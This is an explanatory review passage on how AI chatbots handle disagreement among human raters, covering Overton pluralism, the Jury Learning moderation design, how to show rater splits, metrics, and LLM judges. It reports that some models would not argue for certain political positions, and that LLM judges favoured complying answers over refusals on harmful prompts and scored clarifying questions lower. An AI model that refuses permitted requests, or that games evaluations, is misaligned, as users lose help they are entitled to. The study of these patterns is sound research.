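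One of their remedies is to state the support or certainty behind each view, but support and certainty are different quantities. A claim with almost no evidence can have the support of 20 percent of the public, and a chatbot that reported only that figure would make the problem worse.

A better safeguard is to separate the question's facts from its values before looking for several views. If a user asks whether schools should require the measles vaccine, the answer can state the evidence on safety without presenting an opposing view, then set out the disagreement about how far protecting other children should limit a parent's choice.

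Some factual questions are still open, such as a diagnosis that experienced clinicians disagree about. The patient should hear both views because the disagreement is among people qualified to judge the evidence. A poll of the general public couldn't establish that such a disagreement exists.

### Who decides what is reasonable

Whoever sets the boundaries of an Overton window has considerable influence over the answers. A developer could leave the choice to the public by including every view with at least, say, 5 percent support. This requires a survey large enough to detect those views. A panel of ten would usually miss a view that 5 percent of people hold, whereas a panel of 60 would miss it only about 5 percent of the time.

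The window depends as much on the population as on the threshold. For the question about an underage user buying beer, a window based on American respondents might omit the religious prohibition of alcohol, which two of the three raters in the Arabic study considered essential. Only four of the works that met Wu and Bodhwani's stricter criteria dealt with Overton pluralism, and none of the four compared windows between countries or between groups within a country.

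Developers' training choices limit which views a model will present. *POW* (2025) tested which political positions language models would argue for on request. Most would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions of the left or right, or for views that were economically right-wing and socially liberal. Most did argue for positions further out on the liberal left, close to their own default. The models tested are now old, and successive versions of Meta's Llama had already become willing to argue for a wider range of positions. But a model that can't argue for a position when asked is unlikely to represent it well in a summary of several.

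No procedure for choosing the window of defensible views is neutral. That is a weak reason to prefer a single answer, because a single answer is also a window, with one view in it, chosen by the same developer with less explanation. If developers published the population, the threshold and any excluded views, outsiders could challenge the boundary and see when a developer had left out a popular view because it was false or dangerous.

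### Longer answers and less usable advice

The person asking about the friend has to decide what to do, possibly tonight, and an answer with a paragraph on each of ten perspectives may not help. Length is also the most common cause of disagreement in the datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, so an answer that covers many views to satisfy people with different values may annoy those who prefer shorter answers.

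Tests of pluralistic models provide little evidence about this drawback. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, gave the OP-GRPO version of Qwen3 8B an average of 4.73 out of 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, compared with 4.37 for the prompted version, but it was rating the answers without having a decision to make. A more relevant experiment would test the models on people's real dilemmas and ask those people a few weeks later whether the answer had helped and whether they had overlooked anything important.

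Much of the problem comes from presenting views as a list. An answer can be organised around what would change the decision:

- If the user only heard a rumour, most people on both sides would want to find out more first.
- If the user is certain, the choice depends on whether they think a friend's right to know outweighs a couple's privacy.
- If the friend has ever said what she would want in this situation, her wishes may settle the matter.

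This covers the main views in three sentences and gives the user a way to choose. A chatbot could also finish with a recommendation and name the best argument against it. That would be more useful to someone who wants a direct answer, but it brings back the concern about one system nudging many people in the same direction. For low-stakes questions such as gold or silver, a direct recommendation seems clearly better.

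### When only one action is possible

Some systems have to act, and a single action can't express two opposing views. If a user gives an AI agent access to their messages and tells it to deal with a situation with a friend, the agent either writes to the friend or doesn't. A moderation system must leave a post up or take it down. Sorensen and colleagues accept that their idea of Overton pluralism needs responses long enough to include several answers.

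The agent can sometimes save a draft to the friend, explain the reasons for and against sending it, and wait for the user's decision. This causes a short delay but avoids sending a message that nobody can take back. Until the user replies, the agent is in effect choosing not to tell the friend, but the user can still choose to tell her.

A moderation system that handles thousands of posts an hour can't ask someone about each one. Its developer needs a rule for choosing between conflicting views, such as a majority vote or extra weight for the people whom a mistake would hurt most, and any rule will override some people's views. The competing views can still appear in the explanation to the person whose post the system removed, and in the instructions for whoever reviews an appeal.

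## Telling users how raters split

Answer C gives the case for telling the friend and the case for staying out of it, but it doesn't show whether the raters split 6 to 4 or 9 to 1. A chatbot could also tell the user how much the people whose judgments shaped or checked the answer disagreed and, if the developer recorded their reasons, why. This is more specific than a remark that opinions differ, which a model can write even if nobody has voted.

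### Measured splits, predicted splits and confidence

Three different numbers could appear beside the advice to tell the friend, and all of them could be 60 percent.

| Display | What the number describes | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| "Six of ten raters preferred this advice" | Votes that people cast | Asking more people, or different ones |
| "We predict that 60 percent of raters would prefer this advice" | A model's estimate of votes that nobody has cast | A better model of the raters |
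| "60 percent confident" | A model's estimate of the chance that its answer is right | More knowledge of the subject |

An interface that shows only "60%" leaves the user to guess whether it means confidence in the answer or support among raters. For a question about a drug dose, 60 percent confidence is a reason to check with a pharmacist. For the friend question, 60 percent support means many people would give different advice, and more facts may not settle the matter.

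A model's probability that a view has majority support can also differ widely from its estimate of how many raters hold that view. A model could give a 98 percent probability that most raters favour telling the friend while predicting that only 60 percent of raters do. A user who saw "98%" might conclude that almost everyone agrees.

### Jury Learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents an early design for showing who disagrees. It classifies toxic comments on social media and is intended for moderators or developers rather than people asking for advice. The design works in five steps.

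1. The developer stores every rating along with facts about the rater. The team used a dataset of 107,620 comments, each scored for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people out of a pool of 17,280. The raters had also given their gender, race, political affiliation and other details.
2. A model learns to predict how each rater would score a new comment, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like. It combines information about the comment, the rater's groups and the individual rater, so it can learn that someone differs from other members of the same groups.
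3. The moderator fills twelve jury seats by describing who should sit in each. One seat might go to any woman, and another to a Black conservative.
4. The system randomly draws raters who fit the descriptions, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with 100 different juries and takes the median of the averages as the verdict. In the evaluation, a verdict of 1 or more counted as toxic.
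5. The moderator sees the verdict, the range of results across juries, and each juror's predicted vote, background and past ratings.

The system also finds the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. Suppose six seats go to a group with a predicted average of 1.4 and six to a group with a predicted average of 0.4. The jury's average is 0.9, so the comment is judged not toxic. Moving two seats from the second group to the first raises the average to 1.07 and reverses the verdict. This shows a moderator how much the verdict depends on who sits on the jury.

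In the paper's example output, eight of twelve jurors, or 67 percent, call a comment toxic, and so do 85 percent of the sampled juries. A reader could easily confuse the two percentages, but the second measures how stable the verdict is. If each juror independently had a two-thirds chance of voting "toxic", about 82 percent of twelve-person juries would have a majority for that verdict. With 101 jurors, the figure would be over 99.9 percent, although a third of the people would still disagree. Presenting the share of juries as public support would therefore hide much of the dissent.

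The same output describes the jurors as having "voted", although none of them has seen the comment. Elsewhere, Gordon and colleagues use the more accurate phrase "predicted to agree". Raters might object if a platform says they voted when they did not.

### How well the simulated jurors matched real ones

Gordon and colleagues tested how well the model predicted people's ratings of new comments, after training on the same people's ratings of other comments. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.61 points on the five-point scale. A standard classifier, which predicts one score for everyone, was off by 0.90. A version that was given the raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals.

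Some of that improvement may come from learning which raters are strict and which are lenient. Gordon and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a standard classifier predicts individual raters far more accurately with a fixed adjustment for each one. They didn't compare their model with that simpler method, so their result doesn't show how well the model captures differences of opinion beyond strictness.

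The team then asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to design juries, and analysed 16 of the results. In the original dataset, the average comment's raters were 74 percent White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members. On average, 13.6 percent of these juries' decisions differed from the standard classifier's. Pairs of raters disagreed 46 percent of the time on the comments whose verdict changed, compared with 37 percent on the rest.

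The 13.6 percent figure doesn't isolate the effect of choosing a different jury, because the comparison also changed the kind of model. Running the new model with a jury that matched the original raters would have separated the two effects. The evaluation also didn't test whether seeing the dissent helped anyone make a better decision.

The team hoped to deploy the system on platforms like Reddit and Discord, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford AI researchers develop new algorithm for more inclusive content moderation* (2022). Later research has mostly developed the prediction step. Xu and Jurgens describe one successor that models combinations of demographic traits and another that generates a small add-on to the language model for each rater. These methods could predict splits more accurately, but they don't settle how to explain a split to a user.

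### How people respond to conflicting or hesitant answers

Several experiments have tested displays that resemble a rater split. Those described here showed participants conflicting answers from a single model or the model's statements of uncertainty, mostly on questions with a correct answer. None showed participants how real raters had split.

In *One vs. Many* (2024), Lee, Son and colleagues asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave an initial answer, then read one, two or three AI-written passages. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which was correct, or Germany. People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable. Conflict improved comprehension when people read two passages, but not when they read three, after adjustment for the share of correct passages.

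People were less likely to give up their own answer when the passages conflicted. When the passages agreed, or there was only one, 54 of the 57 people who started with a different answer switched to the AI's answer. When three passages split 2 to 1, 38 of 54 people switched to the majority's answer, including 11 of the 16 who started with the right answer and then saw it outnumbered. One participant felt confident because Germany "came out twice out of the three passages", although the researchers had chosen that ratio.

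Agreement among a model's answers can be just as misleading. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people a single GPT-4 answer to a question and two sets of ten answers to it, one with the similarities highlighted. They found no statistically significant effect on trust, which is unsurprising with so few participants. In interviews, some said they used agreement among the ten answers as a check. But in a set of answers to a logic puzzle about who has an elder brother, eight of the ten begin by naming Keira, who is the oldest child in her family and so has no elder brother.

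*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested expressions of doubt by giving 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, and the hedges were placed without regard to whether the answer was right. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but".

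| What participants saw | Gave the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. This is a reason for caution about showing users rater splits, because "raters disagreed" is also an impersonal statement. People who saw impersonal hedges were more likely to blame conflicting information or a hard question, while those who saw first-person hedges more often blamed the AI's limits.

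The hedges may also have affected how people treated answers without them. In the first-person group, accuracy was 75.7 percent on hedged answers and 73.6 percent on the others, both well above the 63.9 percent accuracy among people who saw no hedges. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that the hedges made people more careful with all answers. Frequent notices about rater disagreement could similarly make users doubt answers on which every rater agreed.

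Other research supports the broad finding that people rely less on an AI that seems inconsistent or unsure. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants gave the same answer as the AI 85 percent of the time when its response was consistent and 62 percent when it wasn't. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that users overestimate a model's accuracy, but judge its reliability better when its wording reflects its confidence.

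In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 68 percent when it began "I'm fairly sure it's". A phrase such as "some raters disagreed" could also mislead users, because it fits both a 55 to 45 split and a 95 to 5 split. A count such as "six of ten" is clearer, but Kim and colleagues warn that people often misread numerical expressions of uncertainty, so developers should test whether users understand it.

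It is unclear how well these findings apply to the friend question. Relying less on a medical answer helps when the answer is wrong, but the friend question has no answer key, so researchers can't check whether someone relied too much on the advice to tell her.

### What a vote of six to four can show

Even if users understand the count perfectly, ten votes say little about opinion in a wider population. The Wilson interval gives a range of population shares that are reasonably compatible with a vote. If p is the observed share and n is the number of raters, then

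middle of the range = (p + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)

distance to each end = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))

For a 95 percent interval, z is 1.96. With six votes out of ten, the interval is centered on 57 percent and extends 26 points in each direction.

| Votes for telling the friend | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 30% to 95% |
| 4 of 4 | 51% to 100% |
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
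| 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% |

With ten raters, a chatbot can't reliably say which view is more common. Even 60 votes out of 100 barely rule out an even split. But a six-to-four split among ten raters does show that the smaller side is unlikely to be tiny. If only 5 percent of the population favoured staying out of it, the chance of four or more such votes out of ten would be about 0.1 percent, leaving misclicks aside. The chatbot could honestly say, "We asked ten people. Six preferred telling her and four preferred staying out of it, so both views have support, but we can't say which is more common."

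Showing splits only on questions that look contested would exaggerate the disagreement. Suppose 80 percent of the population would tell the friend. Ten random raters would still split 6 to 4 or more evenly about 12 percent of the time. If the chatbot showed only those cases, users would see close votes on questions that most people agree about. Asking a new group of raters about each question that looks contested, and showing only their votes, would avoid this bias.

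The Wilson formula doesn't apply to predicted splits. Jury Learning simulates 100 juries, which reduces the effect of chance in choosing jurors but adds no new opinions. As Gordon and colleagues acknowledge, the median verdict can withstand errors about a few jurors, but not an error that affects most of them.

### Questions that nobody has rated

Most questions users type are new, so no vote exists to display. The developer could show the vote on a similar question, but small differences between questions can change the vote. Raters who split 6 to 4 when the user had seen the partner with someone else might mostly advise waiting if the user had only heard a rumour. The chatbot would have to quote the question the raters answered and let the user judge how well it fits.

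The developer could also show a predicted split. This would work for every question, but reward models that predict a spread of ratings are still poor at recognising contested pairs. Until they improve, a precise figure such as 62 percent would usually imply more accuracy than the model has. Asking people after the question arrives would produce a real vote, but it takes time and would mean showing a private question to strangers. Polling makes more sense for common questions, which a developer can rewrite without personal details and put to a large panel in advance.

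Real votes can also reflect something other than what the user cares about. Raters compare whole answers, and in the public datasets they most often split over length. If four of ten raters disliked an answer recommending a gold necklace because it was 356 words long, telling the user that "four of ten disagreed" would wrongly suggest that they preferred silver. If the developer plans to display the split, it would be better to ask raters directly, "Should this person tell her friend?"

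### Whose opinions the numbers represent

The interval also assumes that raters are a random sample of the people whose opinions matter to the user, and paid raters rarely are. Xu, Santosh and Plank recommend recruiting raters the way survey respondents are recruited, with quotas for different groups, and weighting the results to match the target population. An analysis they cite found that major developers had almost stopped reporting raters' backgrounds after 2022. Without that information, outsiders can't check whose opinions a split represents.

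Weighting raters to match the chatbot's users can reverse a result. Suppose 80 of 100 raters are under 40 and 56 of them favour telling the friend, while only 4 of the 20 older raters do. Unweighted, 60 percent are in favour. If half the chatbot's users are over 40, the weighted result is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 45 percent. This estimate is rough because the confidence interval for 4 votes out of 20 runs from 8 to 42 percent. Weighting corrects only for traits that the developer recorded.

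Letting users choose the raters, as moderators do in Jury Learning, would make the choice visible, but someone who wants permission to stay quiet could adjust the jury until it agreed. A fixed panel with published membership, plus separate results for groups large enough to report, would be harder to manipulate.

### Following the majority

A percentage may push users towards the more popular choice, as the 2 to 1 split among AI passages did. Following the majority can be reasonable on a factual question if the raters are knowledgeable and judged independently. On the friend question, a 60 percent majority for telling her is a weak reason to tell her, particularly if the user knows the friend and the raters don't.

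Leaving out the numbers also has a drawback, because a user who reads two equally long arguments may assume they have equal support. Whether to show the numbers depends on the question. If the user asks whether most people would want to know about an affair, a good survey answers the question. If the user asks what to do, the chatbot could give the reasons first and offer the raters' split to anyone who wants it.

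Raters' reasons are probably more useful to users than the vote. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that communication about disagreement should include people's justifications for their judgments. Gordon and colleagues cite a study with a simulated AI system in which users reviewed more of the contentious cases themselves when they saw arguments for competing options instead of only the distribution of opinions. Xu, Santosh and Plank recommend courts as a precedent. A divided court issues one binding ruling and publishes the dissenting judges' reasons with it. A platform that removes a post could likewise tell its author how the reviewers voted and why some wanted to keep it up.

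The comparison has limits because judges are publicly accountable for their rulings and raters aren't. Gordon and colleagues warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. The platform chooses the raters, the question and the rule for combining votes, so if it tells a user that "eight of twelve jurors" wanted a post removed, it should also say who made the final decision.

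### Protecting the raters

The details that make a split informative can also reveal how individual raters voted. If the chatbot reports that the only rater over 65 advised staying out of it, anyone who knows that this person took part learns their view on infidelity. Hiding groups below a minimum size helps, but when a larger group is unanimous, the report still reveals every member's vote, as in "All eight Muslim raters chose B."

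Jury Learning's interface carries a larger risk, because it shows individual jurors' backgrounds and past ratings. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could identify a rater by matching these records with other data. They also note that traits such as sexual orientation are highly private but useful for forming a diverse jury. They suggest warning raters about the risk of being identified and exploring differential privacy, which adds random noise to published results so that they reveal little about any one person.

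The noise distorts results more for small panels. At one common setting, it typically shifts a count by one or two votes. That would hardly matter with 600 votes out of 1,000, but it could easily turn a 6 to 4 result into a tie. With only ten raters, a safer display would give the overall count and paraphrase the reasons on each side, without any personal details.

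## How to tell whether disagreement was handled well

Most tests of a language model compare its output with a right answer. On questions about the maximum dose of a drug, for example, accuracy is the share the model answers correctly. The friend question has no correct answer. A developer could score the model against the majority label, "tell her", but then a model that predicts "stay out of it" gets no credit, although four in ten raters chose that answer. Scoring against individual votes doesn't reward a model for recognising the disagreement either, because the model still does best by always predicting "tell her".

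Researchers therefore use other measures, some of which apply to a particular behaviour. For example, they measure coverage and validity for answers that set out several views, and selective risk for systems that abstain. Three more general measures show how well a model predicts raters' votes.

### Distance between predicted and observed votes

The Learning with Disagreements shared tasks are competitions in which research teams predict how raters voted, rather than only which side won. According to Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, the third of these competitions scored predictions for categories by their Manhattan distance from the actual votes. If s is the share of raters who chose A and ŝ is the predicted share, then for two options

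distance = |s − ŝ| + |(1 − s) − (1 − ŝ)| = 2 × |s − ŝ|

Suppose six of ten raters prefer A and the model predicts that 80 percent will. The L1 distance between the two distributions is |0.6 − 0.8| + |0.4 − 0.2| = 0.4. A prediction of 100 percent would give 0.8, and a prediction of 60 percent would give zero. Total variation distance is half the L1 distance, so a score is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which one they used.

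The distance can be small even when a model completely omits a rare view, as in the earlier example of a model that never suggests letting the partner confess. The measure is also unreliable when few people vote. If the wider pool splits 60 to 40, three raters can't produce that split, so even a model that correctly predicts 60 percent will have an average distance of 0.46 from their votes. With ten raters, the average falls to 0.24.

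With few raters, Manhattan distance can favor a model that exaggerates agreement. If the pool splits 80 to 20 and three people vote on each item, a model that predicts unanimity has an average distance of 0.40, slightly better than the 0.41 of a model that predicts the true 80 percent. Squared error avoids this problem because its average is lowest when the model predicts the true share.

### Individual raters and contested items

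The shared tasks also measure the share of individual votes that a model predicts incorrectly. This measure suits systems such as Jury Learning, which simulate particular people, but it requires other votes from the same people. The error rate also can't reach zero if raters contradict themselves. When Bazaid and Zubiaga's raters saw a comment again in a later batch, they repeated their earlier verdict 93 percent of the time, and Xu and Jurgens cite much lower consistency on other tasks.

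A low error rate doesn't show that a model can predict disagreement. Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist. They agreed on 66 percent of comments and split 2 to 1 on the other 34 percent. A model that assigned the majority's verdict to every rater would never predict a disagreement. It would get one vote in three wrong on the split comments and none wrong on the rest, so its overall error rate would be only 11 percent.

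The third measure tests whether a model can identify contested items. Researchers often report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are contested) and recall (the share of contested items that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that flagged every comment in the Arabic dataset would have a recall of 100 percent, a precision of 34 percent and an F1 of 0.51. Bazaid and Zubiaga therefore report how many comments each model flags alongside its F1. They also use AUROC, the ranking test on which single-score reward models did no better than guessing. Detection scores don't measure direction, so a model that predicts a 60 to 40 split in favor of telling the friend gets the same score as one that predicts 60 to 40 against.

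Detection also depends on what counts as disagreement. For ratings on a scale, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an Opposition Index that separates opposed camps from a general spread:

index = 2 × min(share of low ratings, share of high ratings) × (1 − share of middle ratings)

On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings of 1 and 2 are low and ratings of 4 and 5 are high. The index distinguishes the two earlier sets of ratings that had the same mean and variance. It is 1 for five 2s and five 4s, and 0.16 for one 1, one 2, six 3s, one 4 and one 5. However, it treats a mild split between 2s and 4s the same as a split between 1s and 5s.

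Zhang and Çöltekin trained models to predict disagreement from the text of offensive, hateful and toxic comments. The rank correlation between predicted and observed variance was between 0.29 and 0.45, and the models often underestimated opposition on the most polarised items. Their F1 of 0.92 for detecting any difference between ratings on the toxicity dataset may not reflect predictive skill. A program that flagged every comment would score the same if 85 percent of comments had at least one differing rating, which is plausible with five raters and a five-point scale.

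### What the scores show in practice

Scoring systems against the full distribution of raters' votes can change which one looks best. In EXIST 2023, a shared task on sexism in English and Spanish tweets, six raters of varied age and gender judged each tweet. Bazaid and Zubiaga report that the team that ranked first on single verdicts came 14th to 16th when the organisers scored predicted vote shares. The best system that predicted vote shares scored 64.2 against the full distribution, compared with 57.3 for the best system that gave only a verdict.

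Bazaid and Zubiaga compared training methods more directly on the Arabic dataset by training two small Arabic language models on three versions of the same votes. The table shows the two models' average results on comments from all three dialects. Macro-F1 measures how well a model predicts the majority label, giving equal weight to sexist and non-sexist comments.

| Training target | Macro-F1 (higher is better) | Manhattan distance (lower is better) |
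|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.765 | 0.496 |
| Share of raters who said "sexist" | 0.774 | 0.462 |
| Each rater's own vote | 0.774 | 0.447 |

Keeping the disagreement brought the predictions closer to the votes without reducing performance on majority labels. But Manhattan distance also increases when a model gets the majority label wrong. A model that always predicted the majority label correctly, with 100% certainty, would have an average distance of about 0.23 on this dataset. That is half the lowest distance in the table, even though the model would never predict a split. A lower distance by itself is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned where people disagree.

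Separate results for contested and unanimous comments are more informative than combined results. Training on vote shares brought predictions closer to the raters' votes on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. Neither of the methods that kept the disagreement could reliably identify which comments were contested. The improvement on contested comments probably comes partly from less extreme predictions on every comment, which also make results worse where raters agree.

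Models with similar overall scores can also make very different mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra, a large OpenAI model, had a Macro-F1 of 0.799, compared with 0.771 for the better of the two small models trained on majority labels. GPT-5.6 Terra too often labelled religious advice about modesty and neutral debate about gender roles as sexist, while the small models missed implicit sexism. A platform that compared only the scores would not see that its choice of model also affects which users' posts it removes by mistake.

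### Whether reasoning helps models predict disagreement

A developer who can't afford several votes on every item might ask a language model to estimate how raters would split. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning improves these estimates. They compared DeepSeek-R1 models, whose reasoning comes from training on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models built from the same base models. The models ranged from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The five datasets covered hate speech, three kinds of emotion in online posts, and preferences between chatbot answers in HelpSteer2. From each dataset, the researchers took 1,000 random items and 200 closely split ones, on which between a third and a half of raters were in the minority.

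On the closely split items, the reasoning models predicted the vote shares better than ordinary models in only 18 percent of comparisons. On random items, they did better in 62 percent of comparisons of the distance between predicted and actual vote shares, but in only 40 percent of comparisons of whether predicted variance rose and fell with the raters' actual variance. Making them reason for longer rarely helped.

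Asking the ordinary chat models to think step by step improved their predictions in 70 percent of comparisons on closely split items, so reasoning itself may not be the problem. Ni and colleagues also read 40 examples on which the two kinds of model disagreed. In 85 percent of them, the reasoning model's output focused on the rating guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model's output took raters' different backgrounds into account. This fits the idea that training on problems with one right answer leads a model to treat other problems as if they had one too, but the study didn't isolate the cause. Newer reasoning models may behave differently.

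How the developer asks for the estimate matters even more. The developer can ask the model what percentage of raters would say yes, or ask ten times for the most likely verdict and count the answers. On closely split items, asking for a percentage gave better predictions in 98 percent of comparisons. If a model predicts with high confidence that most raters favour telling the friend, it can answer "tell her" all ten times, even if it also predicts that 40 percent of them would disagree.

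The minority share on the closely split items is always between a third and a half, so a baseline that always predicted 50 percent would be wrong by at most 17 points. The language models' errors, averaged over model sizes, ranged from 19 to 29 points depending on the dataset and method.

That program would do badly on items where raters agree, so developers need to test on both kinds of item. In Ni and colleagues' results for HelpSteer2, ModernBERT, a small model they trained on human votes, was off by only 9 points on closely split pairs, far better than any of the large models. But on random pairs, the correlation between its predicted variance and the actual variance was 0.003. It had probably learned to predict a fairly even split for almost every pair.

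### LLM judges on contested pairs

A model that correctly predicts a split among raters may still answer the friend question badly. Developers often use LLM judges to evaluate answers. Zhang and colleagues tested a widely used judging prompt on their two datasets and counted how often the judge picked a winner instead of a tie.

| Raters' votes on the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
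| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly contested | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner about as often on contested pairs as on pairs where raters agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often on contested pairs overall, but not on the strongly contested ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call contested pairs ties. Calling them ties would avoid rewarding one side, but would also record firm disagreement as indifference. A judge that could report "raters would split" as a separate verdict would be more useful.

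Zhang and colleagues also found that, in contested pairs from prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the judge tended to prefer compliance to refusal. When one answer complied and the other refused, the complying answer won 68 percent of the time and lost 18 percent. When both refused, answers that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77 percent of the time, while those that plainly stated an inability to comply won 22 percent. A developer who prefers brief refusals would therefore get lower scores for a policy that many raters support. These figures cover only the judge's choices, so they don't show whether raters leaned the same way.

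The judge also scored clarifying questions lower. On a set of underspecified prompts, answers that asked what the user meant averaged 6.94 out of 10, while answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48. The two kinds of answer may not have come from the same prompts, which could explain some of the gap. But if developers use such scores to choose between models, they will favour long answers over a short question, even when the question would resolve the ambiguity.

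### Removing divisive prompts

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the same bias in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge to score answers to real user requests. They ran the answers of the five highest-ranked models through their five-way classifier and ranked the prompts by the average conflict it predicted. They read the 50 prompts with the most predicted conflict, which were the top 5 percent.

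On the 21 prompts that raised a dispute over whether to comply or refuse, the benchmark's judge preferred the complying answer every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. In six of those, a model asked for clarification, and the judge preferred the other answer in five. Six cases are far too few to estimate reliably how often asking for clarification loses (the 95 percent interval is 44 to 97 percent), but the result agrees with the larger tests.

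The researchers propose that general benchmarks use only prompts on which raters largely agree, and that developers use distributional reward models to find and remove the rest. If the judge always favours compliance, its verdicts on the 21 prompts reflect that preference more than the quality of the answers, so leaving those prompts out makes the total score fairer to a model with a consistent policy of refusing.

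But removing these prompts also hides the behaviour that developers interested in disagreement most need to see. A chatbot that explains both sides of the friend question and one that always says "tell her" would get the same score on a benchmark that no longer includes such questions. Developers who compete on that score would have no reason to improve their chatbots' answers to them. The classifier also cannot reliably identify the right prompts to remove. At least 21 of the 50 prompts it ranked highest involved neither a dispute over refusing nor an underspecified request.

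Moving the divisive prompts to a separate test would keep the advantage without the loss. The developer could score each prompt according to what a good response should do. Human readers could check whether an answer to a values question represents the main views fairly, and whether a clarifying question would change the advice. If the developer has a fixed policy on refusals, the test could check whether the model follows it. This test would cost more than using one LLM judge, but it only has to cover a small share of prompts.

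### Contested answers to open-ended requests

With three to five raters per item, it is hard to know whether a judge is wrong about a contested answer or the raters were an unusual sample. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reduced that problem in *Artificial Hivemind* by collecting 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to 50 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. They also collected 25 votes on each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four LLM judges. For the language models, the score measured the probability the model assigned to the answer.

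Scores from reward models and judges matched human ratings substantially less well on answers that divided raters, and on answers that raters considered similarly good. Jiang and colleagues conclude that both assume a single standard of quality, and so overrate one of several answers that people like equally on average.

The drop in correlation may overstate the problem. Correlation depends on how much the answers differ in quality, as well as on the size of the model's errors. Suppose a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points everywhere. If average human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point across all answers, the correlation is 0.89. In a group of similarly good answers whose average ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, the same errors give a correlation of 0.51. Average ratings for answers that divide people tend to fall near the middle of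 the scale, so some of the drop on contested answers could come from this narrower spread. Reporting the average error in points alongside the correlation would help to show how much of the drop comes from larger errors rather than the narrower spread.

The study also compares each model's score with the average human rating, so it tests whether models predict the average on contested answers, not whether they can detect disagreement. Most of the disagreement is probably about taste, because more than half of the requests in the larger collection the study drew on asked for creative content, so the results are less informative about conflicts of values.

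Later work confirms that LLM judges have difficulty rating open-ended conversation. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had five people rate each of about 30,000 possible next turns in conversations, most of them written by professional scriptwriters. Individual LLM judges did not reliably predict the human ratings, and a trained combination of several judges raised the correlation with those ratings by about 30 percent. The analysis doesn't separate contested turns from the rest, so the improvement may come mainly from turns the raters agreed on.

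### When a perfect average hides reversed groups

A model can match the overall split exactly and still be wrong about everyone. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this with two groups of equal size. Applied to the friend question, their invented figures could look like this:

| Group | Would tell the friend | Model's prediction | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose partner has cheated on them | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
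| Everyone else | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Both groups together | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The errors cancel because the two groups are the same size, so swapping their shares leaves the overall share at 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 percent. A chatbot that used these predictions to adapt its advice to each user would give most people in both groups advice they disagree with.

Developers can find such errors by measuring the distance within each group and reporting the worst result as well as the average. Estimates for smaller groups are less certain. If eight of ten raters in a group favour telling the friend, the 95 percent interval runs from 49 to 94 percent, which excludes a prediction of 20 percent but not one of 65 percent. The method also works only for groups defined by traits that the developer recorded.

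The opposite mistake is to predict differences between groups that agree. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that tests include questions on which groups give similar answers, because a model that relies on stereotypes may predict a division there too.

### More items or more raters per item

Jiang and colleagues could have spread their 12,500 votes over many more pairs, with fewer raters on each. The table shows what different ways of dividing the same number of votes could achieve. The third column gives the margin of error for a developer's estimate of how common a feature is among the pairs, if the true figure is 30 percent. The other two columns describe pairs on which the wider pool splits 60 to 40.

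| Raters per pair | Pairs | Margin of error | Average Manhattan distance for a perfect prediction | 60–40 pairs that look unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,500 | 0.8 points | 0.96 | 100% |
| 3 | 4,166 | 1.4 points | 0.46 | 28% |
| 5 | 2,500 | 1.8 points | 0.33 | 9% |
| 10 | 1,250 | 2.5 points | 0.24 | 0.6% |
| 25 | 500 | 4.0 points | 0.15 | almost none |

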